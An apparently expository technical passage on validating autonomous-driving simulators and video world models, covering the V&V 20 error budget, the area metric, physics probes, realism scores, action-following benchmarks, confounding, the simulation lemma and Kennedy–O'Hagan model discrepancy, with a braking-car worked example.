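The error of the model itself is only one part of $E$. The Workshop on CFD Uncertainty Analysis (2008), a meeting in Lisbon on flow simulation, used a simple version of the procedure and broke the error down as

$$E = \delta_{\text{model}} + \delta_{\text{num}} + \delta_{\text{input}} - \delta_D.$$

Here $\delta_{\text{num}}$ is the numerical error, $\delta_{\text{input}}$ comes from wrong input values, and $\delta_D$ is the error of measurement. Engineers do not know these three errors, but they can estimate how large each is likely to be. If the errors are independent, their combined uncertainty is

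$$u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_D^2},$$

and the model error should lie within $E \pm u_{\text{val}}$.

Suppose a simulated car stops in 21.0 metres and the real one in 22.4. The numerical uncertainty is 0.1 metres, the uncertainty from inputs such as road friction is 0.4, and the measurement uncertainty is 0.3. Then $E$ is −1.4 metres and $u_{\text{val}}$ is $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.16 + 0.09}$, or about 0.51. The model error therefore lies between about −1.9 and −0.9 metres, which means the simulator stops the car about one to two metres too soon. Halving the input uncertainty would narrow this range more than halving the measurement uncertainty, because it would reduce $u_{\text{val}}$ to 0.37 rather than 0.44.

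The interval's confidence level depends on what the three figures mean. If each is a 95% range, as at the Lisbon workshop, the result is too. If they are standard deviations and the errors follow a bell curve, a 95% interval is twice as wide, from about −2.4 to −0.4 metres. The formula also fails when errors are shared. For example, if a team measures the road's friction once and uses that measurement both in the simulation and to correct the track results, part of the measurement error cancels, but the formula counts the error twice.

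Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, stress that the procedure estimates an error and is not a pass/fail test. Whether 1.9 metres is acceptable depends on the intended use. When $E$ is smaller than $u_{\text{val}}$, the team has learned only that the model error is too small to distinguish from the other uncertainties. This can happen because the model is good or because a poor experiment made $u_{\text{val}}$ large.

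A single measured value is a poor summary when the outcome varies from run to run. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories describe VVUQ 20 as emphasising systems that respond the same way each time. They contrast it with ASME's standard for solid mechanics, which emphasises systems with chance variation and uses a measure called the area metric. Roy and Oberkampf define this metric as

$$d(F, S_n) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left| F(x) - S_n(x) \right| dx.$$

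$F(x)$ is the fraction of simulated runs in which the car stops within distance $x$, and $S_n(x)$ is the corresponding fraction of $n$ real runs. The metric is the area between the two curves, in metres.

If four simulated stops measure 21, 22, 23 and 24 metres and four real ones measure 18, 21, 24 and 27, both averages are 22.5 metres, so comparing averages would show no error. The area metric is 2 metres, because the real stops vary more than the simulated ones. The metric is a good measure of overall disagreement but a weak one for rare disasters. If one real stop in a thousand was 20 metres longer than in the simulator and the rest matched, the metric would be just 0.02 metres.

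Both comparisons need only results and measurements, so they also work for a learned simulator, although the measuring is harder. When a world model produces only video, teams have to estimate the distance to the pedestrian from the generated images and include the error of that estimate in $u_{\text{val}}$. ASME (2026) lists no standard devoted to machine learning in its current portfolio, so teams have to make such adaptations themselves.

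### When the simulator is one network

For a video network, code verification is limited to checking the software, for example that the same starting noise gives the same video on two different chips. Solution verification is even less applicable. OmniDreams makes its images in two passes, and a team could compare the result with that of four. But the extra passes do not bring the video closer to the solution of any known equation, so a difference would show only that the video depends on the number of passes, not which version is more accurate.

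Researchers can still use something like a manufactured solution by training a network on an artificial world whose laws they wrote, then checking whether it has learned them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around stars under Newton's law of gravity and trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

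The researchers then trained the network further on a small number of correct examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet. This should have been easy if the network had already learned something equivalent to Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A program that searched for the formula that best fitted the network's predicted forces found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One of these formulas, $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, does not include distance.

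The formulas themselves are weak evidence, since a search for a neat expression will return something odd when the predictions are bad. Users may also need only orbits, not forces, and the network predicted orbits correctly for solar systems like those in its training data. But the experiment shows that near-perfect prediction there is not evidence that the network learned a general law that would hold elsewhere. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Networks often reconstructed the board incorrectly, yet the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. A video model may likewise track only enough to make the next image plausible.

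This failure can be avoided. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced it partly to how the network received positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and before training, the network treated neighbouring bins as unrelated. Even after training, its map of space was so blurred that a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. They switched to continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to keep small errors from compounding. With a long record of past positions, the improved network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of force.

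This result is encouraging for design, but it will not transfer easily to driving. The researchers knew which restriction to try because they knew that a planet's next position depends only on its last two, provided the time steps are short. A driving model needs a longer memory, because a pedestrian who walks behind a van must still exist when the van no longer hides them.

### Probes of single effects

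When a simulator has no separate parts to test, a team can still test it on separate problems. It can have the video model generate a rolling ball, or a car braking on an empty road, and compare the result with a real recording. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark of this kind, Physics-IQ. It contains two real takes of each of 66 short scenarios involving solids, liquids, light, heat and magnetism. A model receives the start of a video and generates the rest. It scores 100 if its video differs from the real one no more than the two real takes differ from each other.

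The best model tested scored 29.5. Sora, whose videos were the hardest to tell from real ones, scored 10.0, so visual quality did not indicate physical accuracy. A few months later, MAGI-1's developers reported that their model scored 56.0 when it continued a stretch of real video, but only 30.2 when it started from a single image. These scores date from the first half of 2025 and are weak evidence about the video models of late 2026. The gap between MAGI-1's two scores still matters here because a braking test in OmniDreams also starts from a single image, which contains no direct information about how fast anything is moving.

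Even a perfect score would be weaker evidence than success on a unit problem is for a physics program. An engineer who validates a tyre equation knows that the complete simulator will use it when the car brakes for a pedestrian. Nothing guarantees that a network handles a ball on a table and a car on a road by the same internal means, and the planetary network behaved as if it had a different law for each sample. A probe of a learned simulator therefore only samples its behaviour, and the result supports conclusions about other scenes less strongly the more they differ from those tested.

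Metamorphic tests need no real recording. They rely on cases where a known change in the input must produce a known change in the output. Some examples for the braking car:

- A different coat colour must not change where the pedestrian walks.
- If the car's speed doubles and the braking force stays the same, the braking distance must be four times as long.
- In a mirrored scene on an empty road, the car must stop after the same distance.

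Physics programmers have long used similar checks, such as confirming that a symmetrical problem has a symmetrical solution. A world model starts from random noise, so a team has to repeat each test many times or use the same noise in both versions of the scene.

A failed test of this kind is easy to obtain and is strong evidence of a fault, but a passed test is much weaker evidence that the simulator is right. A simulator in which every car brakes 10% too well would pass all three tests in the list, because they check only whether results are consistent with one another, not whether they are true. The tests also cover only the relationships that somebody thought of. They are best for finding errors before a team pays for track testing. The most important group, the tests that change what the car does, needs its own measurements.

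### What realism scores leave out

Developers of world models more often publish general realism scores. For video, the usual one is the Fréchet Video Distance. A second network, which its developers trained to recognise human actions, turns each real and each generated clip into a long list of numbers called features. The score compares the two sets of features:

$$\text{FVD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

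The vectors $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated clips, and the matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the features vary together. A lower score is better, and 0 means the averages and the variation match exactly.

Fréchet video distance has no physical unit, so nobody can convert it into metres of stopping distance. It compares collections of clips, so it cannot show whether a particular clip matches what would have happened. It is also rather insensitive to motion, which is most of what matters in a braking test. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (Ge et al., 2024) found that badly distorted movement raised the score only slightly when the individual frames still looked good.

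Wu and colleagues distinguish temporal coherence from consistency of the underlying world, which explains why better video scores would not be enough. A video is temporally coherent if each frame follows smoothly from the previous one. Its underlying world is consistent if a possible sequence of real events could have produced the video. A video of a pedestrian who slowly shrinks while standing still can be temporally coherent, but its world is inconsistent because real pedestrians don't shrink like this.

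The standard measure for models of road users is the realism score of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition. Entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The organisers compute features such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and departures from the road. For each feature, they use the 32 versions to estimate how probable the real outcome was. The score is a weighted average between 0 and 1, in which collisions and road departures count most. The leading entries in 2025 scored about 0.79. Even a perfect traffic model would not reach 1, because real traffic could have gone several ways and the model must give each some probability.

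This measure is better than the video distance for questions about traffic because it uses physical quantities and rewards a realistic range of outcomes. But it involves no images, so it can't show whether a policy would detect the pedestrian. It also scores each feature separately, so a model can score well by getting speeds and distances right on average while combining them wrongly. Finally, the recorded traffic shows only how people responded to the vehicle that was there, not what the pedestrian would do if a new policy drove more aggressively.

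Waabi's paired tests, which it runs with self-driving trucks, come closer to the question at hand. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, argues that matching overall statistics is not enough. Two sets of drives may contain equally many hard brakes, but in the simulator the truck may brake for pedestrians who are not there, and on the road for scraps of tyre. She proposes comparing pairs of drives instead. Waabi records a real drive, builds a digital copy of the scene, and lets the same version of the driving software drive in it for tens of seconds. It then compares the truck's simulated path with its real one:

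$$\text{realism score} = (1 - \text{average relative distance}) \times 100.$$

The 99.7% score is Waabi's measurement of its own simulator. Urtasun does not give the number of drives or say what the distance is relative to, so the score is hard to interpret. A truck at 90 km/h covers 500 metres in 20 seconds. If the score divides by the distance travelled, a 0.3% error averages 1.5 metres, which is small for a lane change but large for an emergency stop. The five examples on the company's page, which score from 99.0% to 99.8%, all involve changing lanes or letting other vehicles merge. These data fall far short of supporting Urtasun's claim that the result is "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator reproduces real driving.

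The method is still the best of the three, because it tests the policy's response and can expose errors that cancel in the averages. Its weakness is that the real and simulated drives can differ by chance even when neither is wrong. In a copied scene where the pedestrian reacts to the truck, for example, the simulated pedestrian may reasonably hesitate when the real one walked on. A team could repeat both drives many times and compare the two sets of stopping distances using the area metric, which would give a result in metres. This is practical on a track with a dummy.

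### Hybrid simulators

Some developers avoid the problem of one inseparable network by using a network for less of the simulator. Urtasun contrasts black-box simulators, which generate sensor data directly, with controllable ones, which have separate modules for components such as road users' behaviour, the sensors and the delays in the truck's computer. Waabi's simulator is controllable, although it also relies on neural networks. OmniDreams is also a hybrid, because its network generates only the images.

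Dividing a simulator into components brings back much of the established procedure. A report by the National Academies notes that both kinds of verification are easier when a model consists of submodels that people can test separately. An engineer can check the braking equations against an exact solution and then against a real car on an empty track, and can compare the traffic model with recorded pedestrians. Only the images still have to be validated as the output of a network, and this is also easier because the simulator records where everything is. If AlpaSim places a pedestrian 12 metres ahead, a team can measure whether the pedestrian in the generated image appears at that distance.

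But the connections between modules are a new source of error. Suppose somebody adds "heavy snow" to the text that guides the images. The street turns white and the pedestrian becomes harder to see, but the car still brakes as if on dry asphalt unless somebody also changes the friction in the vehicle program. The simulated stopping distance is then wrong by many metres, even if each module is excellent on its own. A single network trained on winter driving might have learned that braking distances are longer on snow.

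Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for the car industry in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*. They reviewed five frameworks for judging simulations, including NASA's standard and Sandia's maturity scale, and found that all five assess one model at a time. None has a systematic way to work out the credibility of an assembly from that of its parts. Errors that are tolerable in each part can add up, and the parts can interact in ways that testing them separately doesn't reveal. Shaw and colleagues agree that in complex systems the coupling between subsystems is a dominant source of uncertainty at the top of the hierarchy. One part can also push another outside its validation domain, as when a traffic model sends a pedestrian sprinting towards the camera of an image network whose data includes only people walking.

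A hybrid still needs tests of the complete system, though it needs fewer of them to locate a fault. Barbedienne and colleagues suggest replacing one submodel with a simpler or deliberately degraded version and observing how much the final result changes. They say the idea still needs a worked-out method, but developers of driving simulators already have what they need to try it. A team could run the same braking test twice, changing only the source of the images, from OmniDreams to a reconstruction. NVIDIA came close to this when it compared the rankings of its policies under the two. If the stopping distance changes by 10 centimetres, the choice of image generator matters little for this scene, although both generators could share an error. If it changes by 2 metres, the team should spend most of its remaining effort on the images, and only a run with the real car will show which result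 to trust.

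## Whether the simulated world responds correctly to the agent's actions

A recording shows what followed the actions somebody actually took. Testing a new policy requires predicting what would follow different actions, and a simulator can match every recording and still get those predictions wrong.

The clearest example comes from simulators whose code people can read. In *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026), large language models wrote programs to simulate business processes from a description of the rules and a set of past records. In one loan office's records, every applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. One program reproduced all the recorded outcomes, but it always used a duration of one day and ignored the durations in its input. When the researchers tested it with an applicant who finished in one second, its answer was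 a day late. Comparing the program's output with the records could not have exposed the fault, because the duration never varied in them. Across four kinds of process, programs written by two of Anthropic's Claude models gave 277 wrong answers to what-if questions, and 207 of those came from programs that had reproduced the relevant record exactly.

A video world model can have the same kind of fault, and nobody can find it by reading the code. Almost every recorded driver brakes when a pedestrian steps out between parked vans, so a model can predict those recordings well by showing the car slowing down whenever a pedestrian appears, whatever the action input. If a developer then tests a policy that does not brake, the simulated car may slow down anyway, and the test will miss the collision.

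### Actions that drivers rarely take

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, trace the problem to what the network learns. Most world models learn

$$p(o' \mid o, a),$$

the probability of the next observation $o'$ given the current observation $o$ and the action $a$. They learn it from data in which a behaviour policy, here human drivers, chose the actions. The estimate is reliable only for combinations of observation and action that the drivers actually produced. A policy under test may produce others, and Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. It is a case of off-policy evaluation, which means using data from one policy to judge another.

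Suppose a company's recordings contain 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian who steps out close to the car, and the driver failed to brake in 10 of them. The model has to learn what happens without braking from those 10, which cover few combinations of speed, light and pedestrian. The company would hardly notice if the model learned nothing from them, because a model that was wrong about all 10 and right about the rest would still be right 99.9% of the time. Collecting more ordinary driving would help only slowly, since every 1,000 further encounters would add about one without braking.

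A good policy can also take actions that the recordings do not contain, such as braking an automated car half a second sooner than any human could.

### Habit and cause

Confounding would remain a problem even with unlimited recordings of human drivers, because drivers choose their actions for reasons that the video may not show. Suppose drivers slow down when they notice feet under a parked van, but the feet are too small to make out in the video. In the recordings, slowing down then tends to come before a pedestrian appears, and a model may learn that slowing down makes pedestrians appear.

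*Shaking the foundations* (2021), a theoretical paper on sequence models that choose actions, sets out the mathematics. Let $u$ stand for what the driver noticed and the video does not show. A model that fits the recordings perfectly computes

$$p(o' \mid o, a) = \sum_u p(o' \mid o, a, u)\, p(u \mid o, a),$$

but a simulator should compute

$$p(o' \mid o, \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_u p(o' \mid o, a, u)\, p(u \mid o).$$

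The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that somebody sets the action from outside. The formulas differ only in their last term. In the first formula, the action counts as evidence about what the driver noticed. It should not count as evidence in a test, because the policy chooses its action from the images alone.

A simulator that perfectly fits recordings of human driving can still make a reckless policy look much safer than it is. In a simplified example, a pedestrian is about to step out from behind one van in 100, which is far too many for a real street but keeps the arithmetic simple. Human drivers slow down for 90% of these pedestrians, and they slow down at 5% of the other vans for unrelated reasons. A simulator that fits the recordings perfectly would then generate a pedestrian in about 15% of the runs in which the car slows down and about 0.1% of the runs in which it does not. The right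 figure is 1% in both cases, because slowing down does not affect whether a pedestrian is there. A policy that never slowed down would therefore meet about a tenth as many pedestrians in the simulator as on the road.

In *ACT-Bench*, Arai, Ishihara and colleagues (2024) found what looks like an example of confounding. They instructed a world model to bring a car to a gradual stop while it followed another car, and in the generated video the car in front stopped too. On real roads, drivers following another car often stop because that car has stopped. Confounding would produce this result, but one video cannot prove that it was the cause.

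If the video shows everything the driver reacted to, the two formulas agree, so better cameras and a longer memory should help. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) stresses that giving the model an action input does not by itself identify how the world would respond to an action nobody chose, and that stronger causal claims need explicit assumptions. Replaying recorded traffic, as OmniDreams does, prevents the car's actions from making pedestrians appear or vanish, but it also prevents those actions from influencing pedestrians at all.

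Questions about a particular recorded drive are even harder to answer, such as Waymo's question of whether a car that yielded could safely have gone ahead. The rest of the recording may contain the evidence needed to answer them, such as a cyclist who came round the corner two seconds later. A world model that starts from the images before the decision does not receive that evidence and may generate a future without the cyclist. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a simulated benchmark that contains both the original outcome and the true outcome of a different action. Neither of the two world models they tested matched the true alternative, even though the task was made easier by runs so short that the car's action did not affect anyone else's movement. They propose transferring what the recording shows into the new viewpoint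 and having the model generate only the rest.

### How small errors add up

Even where the data are plentiful, each step of a run has some error, and later steps build on it. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh first proved in 2002, limits the damage. Let $e$ be the largest error of any single step in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the simulated and the true probability of any event at the next step. If the same policy drives in both worlds, the probability of any event within $H$ steps, such as a collision, satisfies

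$$\left|P_{\text{sim}} - P_{\text{real}}\right| \le 1 - (1 - e)^H \le He.$$

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the middle expression by tracking the overlap between the simulated and real distributions. After one step, they share at least $1 - e$ of their probability. Each further step preserves at least $1 - e$ of the remaining overlap, so at least $(1 - e)^H$ is left after $H$ steps, and the probability of any event at that point can differ between the two worlds by at most $1 - (1 - e)^H$. Treating a collision as a state that the run never leaves extends this bound to collisions at any time during the run.

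A ten-second run at ten steps a second has $H = 100$ steps. If $e$ is 0.001, $He$ is 0.1 and the exact expression gives 0.095. A simulator with this error might show collisions in 2% of runs when the true rate was nearly 12%. To resolve a failure probability of one in a million, the total error must be no more than about one in a million, so $e$ must be no more than about one in a hundred million.

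Nobody can demonstrate that a video model responds correctly to an agent's actions. Total variation measures how far the model's predicted distribution of outcomes is from the real one, but Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, notes that it is hard to estimate or to minimise directly. Training a network to keep its predicted pixels close to the real ones does not guarantee a small total variation. Such a network can generate scenes that could never occur and then base its later predictions on them.

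The limit is looser for a score that accumulates at every step, such as a penalty for each second spent too close to other cars. One early mistake can make all the later steps wrong, so the error can grow with the square of the run's length. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason some researchers limit runs in a learned model to fewer than about 10 steps.

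All of these figures describe the worst case. Lobel and Parr prove that it can occur, using an example in which the real system stays in a good state forever. At each step, the simulator moves with probability $e$ into a bad state and never leaves it, so its errors all go in the same direction and never cancel out. The equivalent in driving would be a simulator whose entire error at every step consisted of extra collisions.

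Most errors do less harm than that. A version of the lemma in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) counts only the part of each error that changes the expected result:

$$\left|V - \hat V\right| \le \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\,\hat V_{h+1}(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat P}\,\hat V_{h+1}(s')\right|\,\right].$$

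For the braking car, $V$ and $\hat V$ are the real and simulated probabilities of a collision, $P$ and $\hat P$ are the real and simulated rules for the next state $s'$, and $\hat V_{h+1}(s')$ is the simulated probability of a collision from $s'$ onwards. If the simulator gets only the colour of a coat wrong and the policy ignores colour, that error adds nothing to the difference between $V$ and $\hat V$. The policy also corrects some errors as it goes, for example by steering back when the car has drifted 20 centimetres in its lane.

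Jiang adds that small position errors do little harm where the result changes smoothly with position. An error of 20 centimetres doesn't matter if the car stops 10 metres short of the pedestrian, but it can determine whether the simulator shows a collision if the car stops 10 centimetres short. Developers need the simulator most for these close cases.

The outer average in the formula covers the situations and actions that the tested policy produces, but a team can usually measure errors only on those that human drivers produced. If the policy produces some combinations of situation and action 100 times as often as the drivers did, the average error under the policy could be 0.1 even though the average on the recordings is 0.001. The measured average puts no limit on the error for combinations that never occur in the recordings.

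### How well driving models follow commands

Action-following means that the simulated world changes correctly when the agent acts differently. At a minimum, the simulated car must go where the policy steers it, which researchers can measure from the generated video.

Arai and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether driving world models follow commanded actions. It contains 2,286 pairs of a short real clip and a path for the car to follow, covering nine manoeuvres such as stopping or curving to the left. A world model continues the clip along the commanded path, and a separate network estimates from the video which manoeuvre the car performed and what path it took. On real clips, this network identified the manoeuvre with 94% accuracy. Vista, an openly available world model from 2024, performed the commanded manoeuvre in 30.7% of cases. Arai and colleagues' own model, Terra, did so in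 44.1%. The comparison favours Terra somewhat, because Terra accepts a new command for every image and Vista accepts only one for every 22 images.

Oefinger and colleagues used the same measuring network to compare Vista with Epona, a model from 2025, as a first trial of a five-level scheme they propose for accepting world models as test tools. They chose 400 clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, and began by checking the instrument. On real clips, its estimated path was on average 0.77 metres from the true one. Its manoeuvre labels agreed with a rule-based classifier on 93.4% of clips, close to the published accuracy. When they scored the Vista videos that Arai and colleagues had released, they got the published 30.7% again. The results for the 400 clips were:

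| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet video distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| A variant more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Car performs the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Car ends within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest horizon with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

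Vista has better visual scores, but Epona follows commands better by every measure. A team that chose between them by how the video looks would pick the simulator that responds worse to the policy. A comparison of two models shows that the rankings can differ, but not how often they do. The models also differ only slightly on the standard video distance, although they differ clearly on its motion-sensitive variant. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers generated Epona's videos themselves, using software that converted the commands to Epona's format.

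The limit of 1.8 metres is half the width of a US traffic lane. A car braking from 50 km/h at 5 m/s² takes 2.8 seconds to stop, so Vista's usable horizon ends while the car is still moving. Epona's horizon is long enough, but half a lane is a loose tolerance for a braking test, where 1.8 metres may be the whole gap between the bumper and a pedestrian. Both models were also poor at starting and stopping. These horizons measure only whether the car's motion matches the command, so they would be just as long if the pedestrians in the video behaved unrealistically.

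When an agent plans with a world model, the model's ability to follow commands also seems to matter more than the appearance of its output. In *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), agents used world models to predict the results of possible actions before choosing one. In one task, an agent moved around a simulated building to identify an object that was partly hidden or at a bad angle. It succeeded 50.3% of the time without a world model and 58.3% with Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters that took its commands as text. A generator about a tenth of that size reached 61.0% after further training on actions and the images that followed them. However, the best result, 64.8%, came from Runway's commercial generator Gen4 without such training, so a strong general model can largely make up for the lack of it. In robot manipulation, where objects touch and move one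 another, the best world model raised success only from 44.5% to 46.5%. *WorldArena* (2026) found a similar split in newer models, with the commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 scoring highest on visual quality but showing limited improvement on measures specific to robots.

### Whether other road users react

Arai and colleagues removed clips in which something in front of the car could have affected the result. Their benchmark therefore measures whether the view moves correctly through the street, but not whether other road users respond to the car.

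Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Simulation*, tested how learned traffic models respond to a car they do not control. These models normally control every road user, including the car whose policy is under test. The researchers made that car replay its recorded path and left everyone else to the model. A human had driven that path, so the model did not have to respond to unusual driving. In one scene, the recorded car stopped at a yellow light, and the simulated car behind failed to react and drove into it. When the model controlled both cars, the first one went through the junction without slowing down, and there was no conflict.

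Across 4,393 scenes, the replayed car lowered the realism score from Waymo's traffic challenge by more than 0.05 in 16.7% of scenes for a model called TrafficBots, 35.6% for GUMP and 0.6% for SMART. When the models controlled every road user, GUMP scored higher than TrafficBots (0.702 against 0.662) and SMART scored highest (0.746). A model's score in that setting was therefore not a reliable guide to how often the replayed car would cause such a drop, although a high score did not imply more drops.

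The way the models were trained explains more of the failures. TrafficBots and GUMP controlled every road user during training, so they could avoid conflicts by making everyone cooperate. SMART was trained on recorded movements. Schofield and colleagues retrained TrafficBots so that each road user had a 10% chance of following its recorded path during training. Failures fell from 16.7% to 7.2% of scenes, while the realism score hardly changed. This simple improvement matters for training agents as well as testing them, because a policy penalized for such collisions could learn not to stop at yellow lights.

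Two papers from November 2026 test reactions in generated video. *ReactDrive* (2026) changes the car's path in five ways in each of 100 scenes per dataset. Compared with other models, its model followed the new paths more closely, showed fewer potential collisions, and did best with human judges. But a simulator with fewer collisions is not necessarily more accurate, because a reckless policy never hits anyone if other drivers always get out of the way. *BirdDreams* (2026) asks its judges to mark specific faults, such as a car that passes through another or fails to brake when somebody cuts in, which is more informative than asking which video they prefer. But judges can only recognise a reaction that looks wrong, so they cannot tell whether the simulator makes 30% of pedestrians freeze when the real figure is 60%. There is also no recording of what those pedestrians would have done.

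### Training on bad driving

One remedy is to give the model examples of bad driving. Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *ReSim*, could not crash real cars, so they recorded 88,000 clips in CARLA, the hand-built driving simulator. Some clips used a competent driving program, and others used steering and speed chosen at random. They trained their world model on these clips together with 85,000 real clips with recorded actions and 4 million clips from online driving videos. Although the paper does not emphasise it, random steering also removes confounding within CARLA, as random assignment does in a medical trial, because the steering cannot depend on anything a driver noticed.

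To measure the effect of the CARLA clips, they generated video for 540 real driving clips from Waymo and estimated how far the car strayed from the commanded path. The score was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for their model without the CARLA clips and 0.86 with them. Real video scores 0.58 because the measurement is imperfect, so the CARLA clips removed about half of the model's error above that level. This is a substantial gain, but the test used paths from ordinary, competent driving. For dangerous actions, the main evidence is that human judges preferred the model's videos for realism and for following the path.

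The world model can also learn CARLA's errors. If CARLA's tyres grip too well, or its pedestrians never step back, the model may reproduce these errors in video that looks like a real street. An engineer can correct such an error in CARLA's code, but not in a network trained on CARLA's clips and millions of others. Yang and colleagues also used CARLA's penalties for collisions and other faults to train the network that scores the generated drives. The world model and the scoring network may therefore share an error, which the scores would not reveal. A company that adopts this method needs to validate CARLA as well, at least for the manoeuvres that CARLA supplies.

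Robot developers can collect failures more easily, because a dropped cup does little harm. *ProWorld* (2026) compares a robot world model before and after its developers added failure data to its training. According to the lines they fitted to 12 combinations of policy and task, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would have scored about 26% in the simulator before the change and about 19% after it, so the simulator still overrates bad policies, but by less.

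Where examples are missing, a team can at least refuse to rely on the answer. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues wrote software that tests a program on the kind of change a question involves before accepting its answer. If the question is about how long an applicant takes, the software adds an hour to a different applicant's time and checks that this applicant's outcome changes and that nothing earlier does. With these tests, the software accepted only 5 of the 277 wrong answers. It still accepted answers to 80.1% of all questions, though it rejected 7% of the correct answers. Similar tests not aimed at the question let through 205 wrong answers, so varying a few inputs at random is not enough.

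Before relying on a result about late braking, a car company could likewise delay the brakes in other scenes and check that the video changes after that moment and not before. Like any metamorphic test, this could expose a model that ignores the brakes but could not show that the braking distance is right. Unlike the loan office, the company has no exact written rules to test against. It can get real data on the car's own motion by braking late, at randomly chosen moments, in front of a soft dummy on a test track. But the dummy will not freeze, run or step back, so these runs will not show how a pedestrian reacts to a car that is not slowing down.

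## Estimating the error that comes from the model itself

Test-track runs with a dummy measure a simulator's error in the conditions tested. A company also wants to know how large the error may be at higher speeds or in worse light, which depends on what causes it.

Suppose a simulator calculates stopping distance as $v^2/2a$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $a$ its deceleration. The real brakes take 0.2 seconds to build up pressure, during which the car does not slow down, and then decelerate the car at 5 m/s². The real car therefore stops in 12 metres from 10 m/s and in 44 metres from 20 m/s. If an engineer chooses $a$ to match the first distance, the simulator gives 48 metres for the second, and matching the second gives 11 metres for the first. No value of $a$ fits both, because the formula has no term for the delay.

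Model-form uncertainty arises in this way, when a model's structure is wrong and no parameter values can correct it. Parameter uncertainty would be doubt about the value of $a$ in an otherwise correct formula. More tests reduce parameter uncertainty, shorter time steps reduce numerical uncertainty, and better instruments reduce measurement uncertainty, but none of these would add the missing delay to the model. The comparison error in VVUQ 20 includes the effect of the missing delay at each tested speed. Estimating that effect at other speeds requires further assumptions.

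### Adding a correction to the simulator

The best-known method comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*. They add a correction to the simulator's output:

$$z_i = \rho\,\eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is a measurement, $x_i$ the measurement conditions, such as the car's speed, and $\eta$ the simulator's output with parameters $\theta$. The factor $\rho$ scales that output, and $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement noise. The discrepancy function $\delta(x)$ is the error that remains even with the right parameters. Later users often drop $\rho$ because it can be treated as another parameter, as *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015) points out. For the braking car with $a$ at its true value of 5 and $\rho$ at 1, $\delta$ is 2 metres at 10 m/s and 4 metres at 20 m/s.

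Nobody knows $\delta$ in advance, so Kennedy and O'Hagan describe it with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. Before any measurements, the curves average zero everywhere. A common rule for how strongly the values at two conditions $x$ and $x'$ go together is

$$K(x, x') = c^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $c$ sets the typical size of the discrepancy and $\ell$ sets how quickly it changes. A measurement at 10 m/s then reveals a lot about $\delta$ at 11 m/s and almost nothing about it at speeds several times $\ell$ away.

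O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, explains why the correction is necessary, using a simple machine that Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan had studied in a 2014 paper. The machine turns effort $x$ into work. The simulator calculates the work as $\beta x$, and the true efficiency $\beta$ is 0.65. Because of friction, the real machine delivers $0.65x/(1+0.05x)$, which falls further below the straight line as the effort grows. Fitting the simulator without a discrepancy function, to measurements at efforts from 0.1 to 4, gives these estimates:

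| Measurements | Estimate of $\beta$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 |

The fit lowers $\beta$ to make up for the missing friction. With 91 measurements, the estimate is more than six standard deviations from the true value. More data only make the engineer surer of the wrong number.

In another of O'Hagan's examples, an object warms in a hot medium and later cools with it. The simulator fitted to 91 readings from the early warming phase predicts a peak temperature of 19.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6, but the real peak is 12.2.

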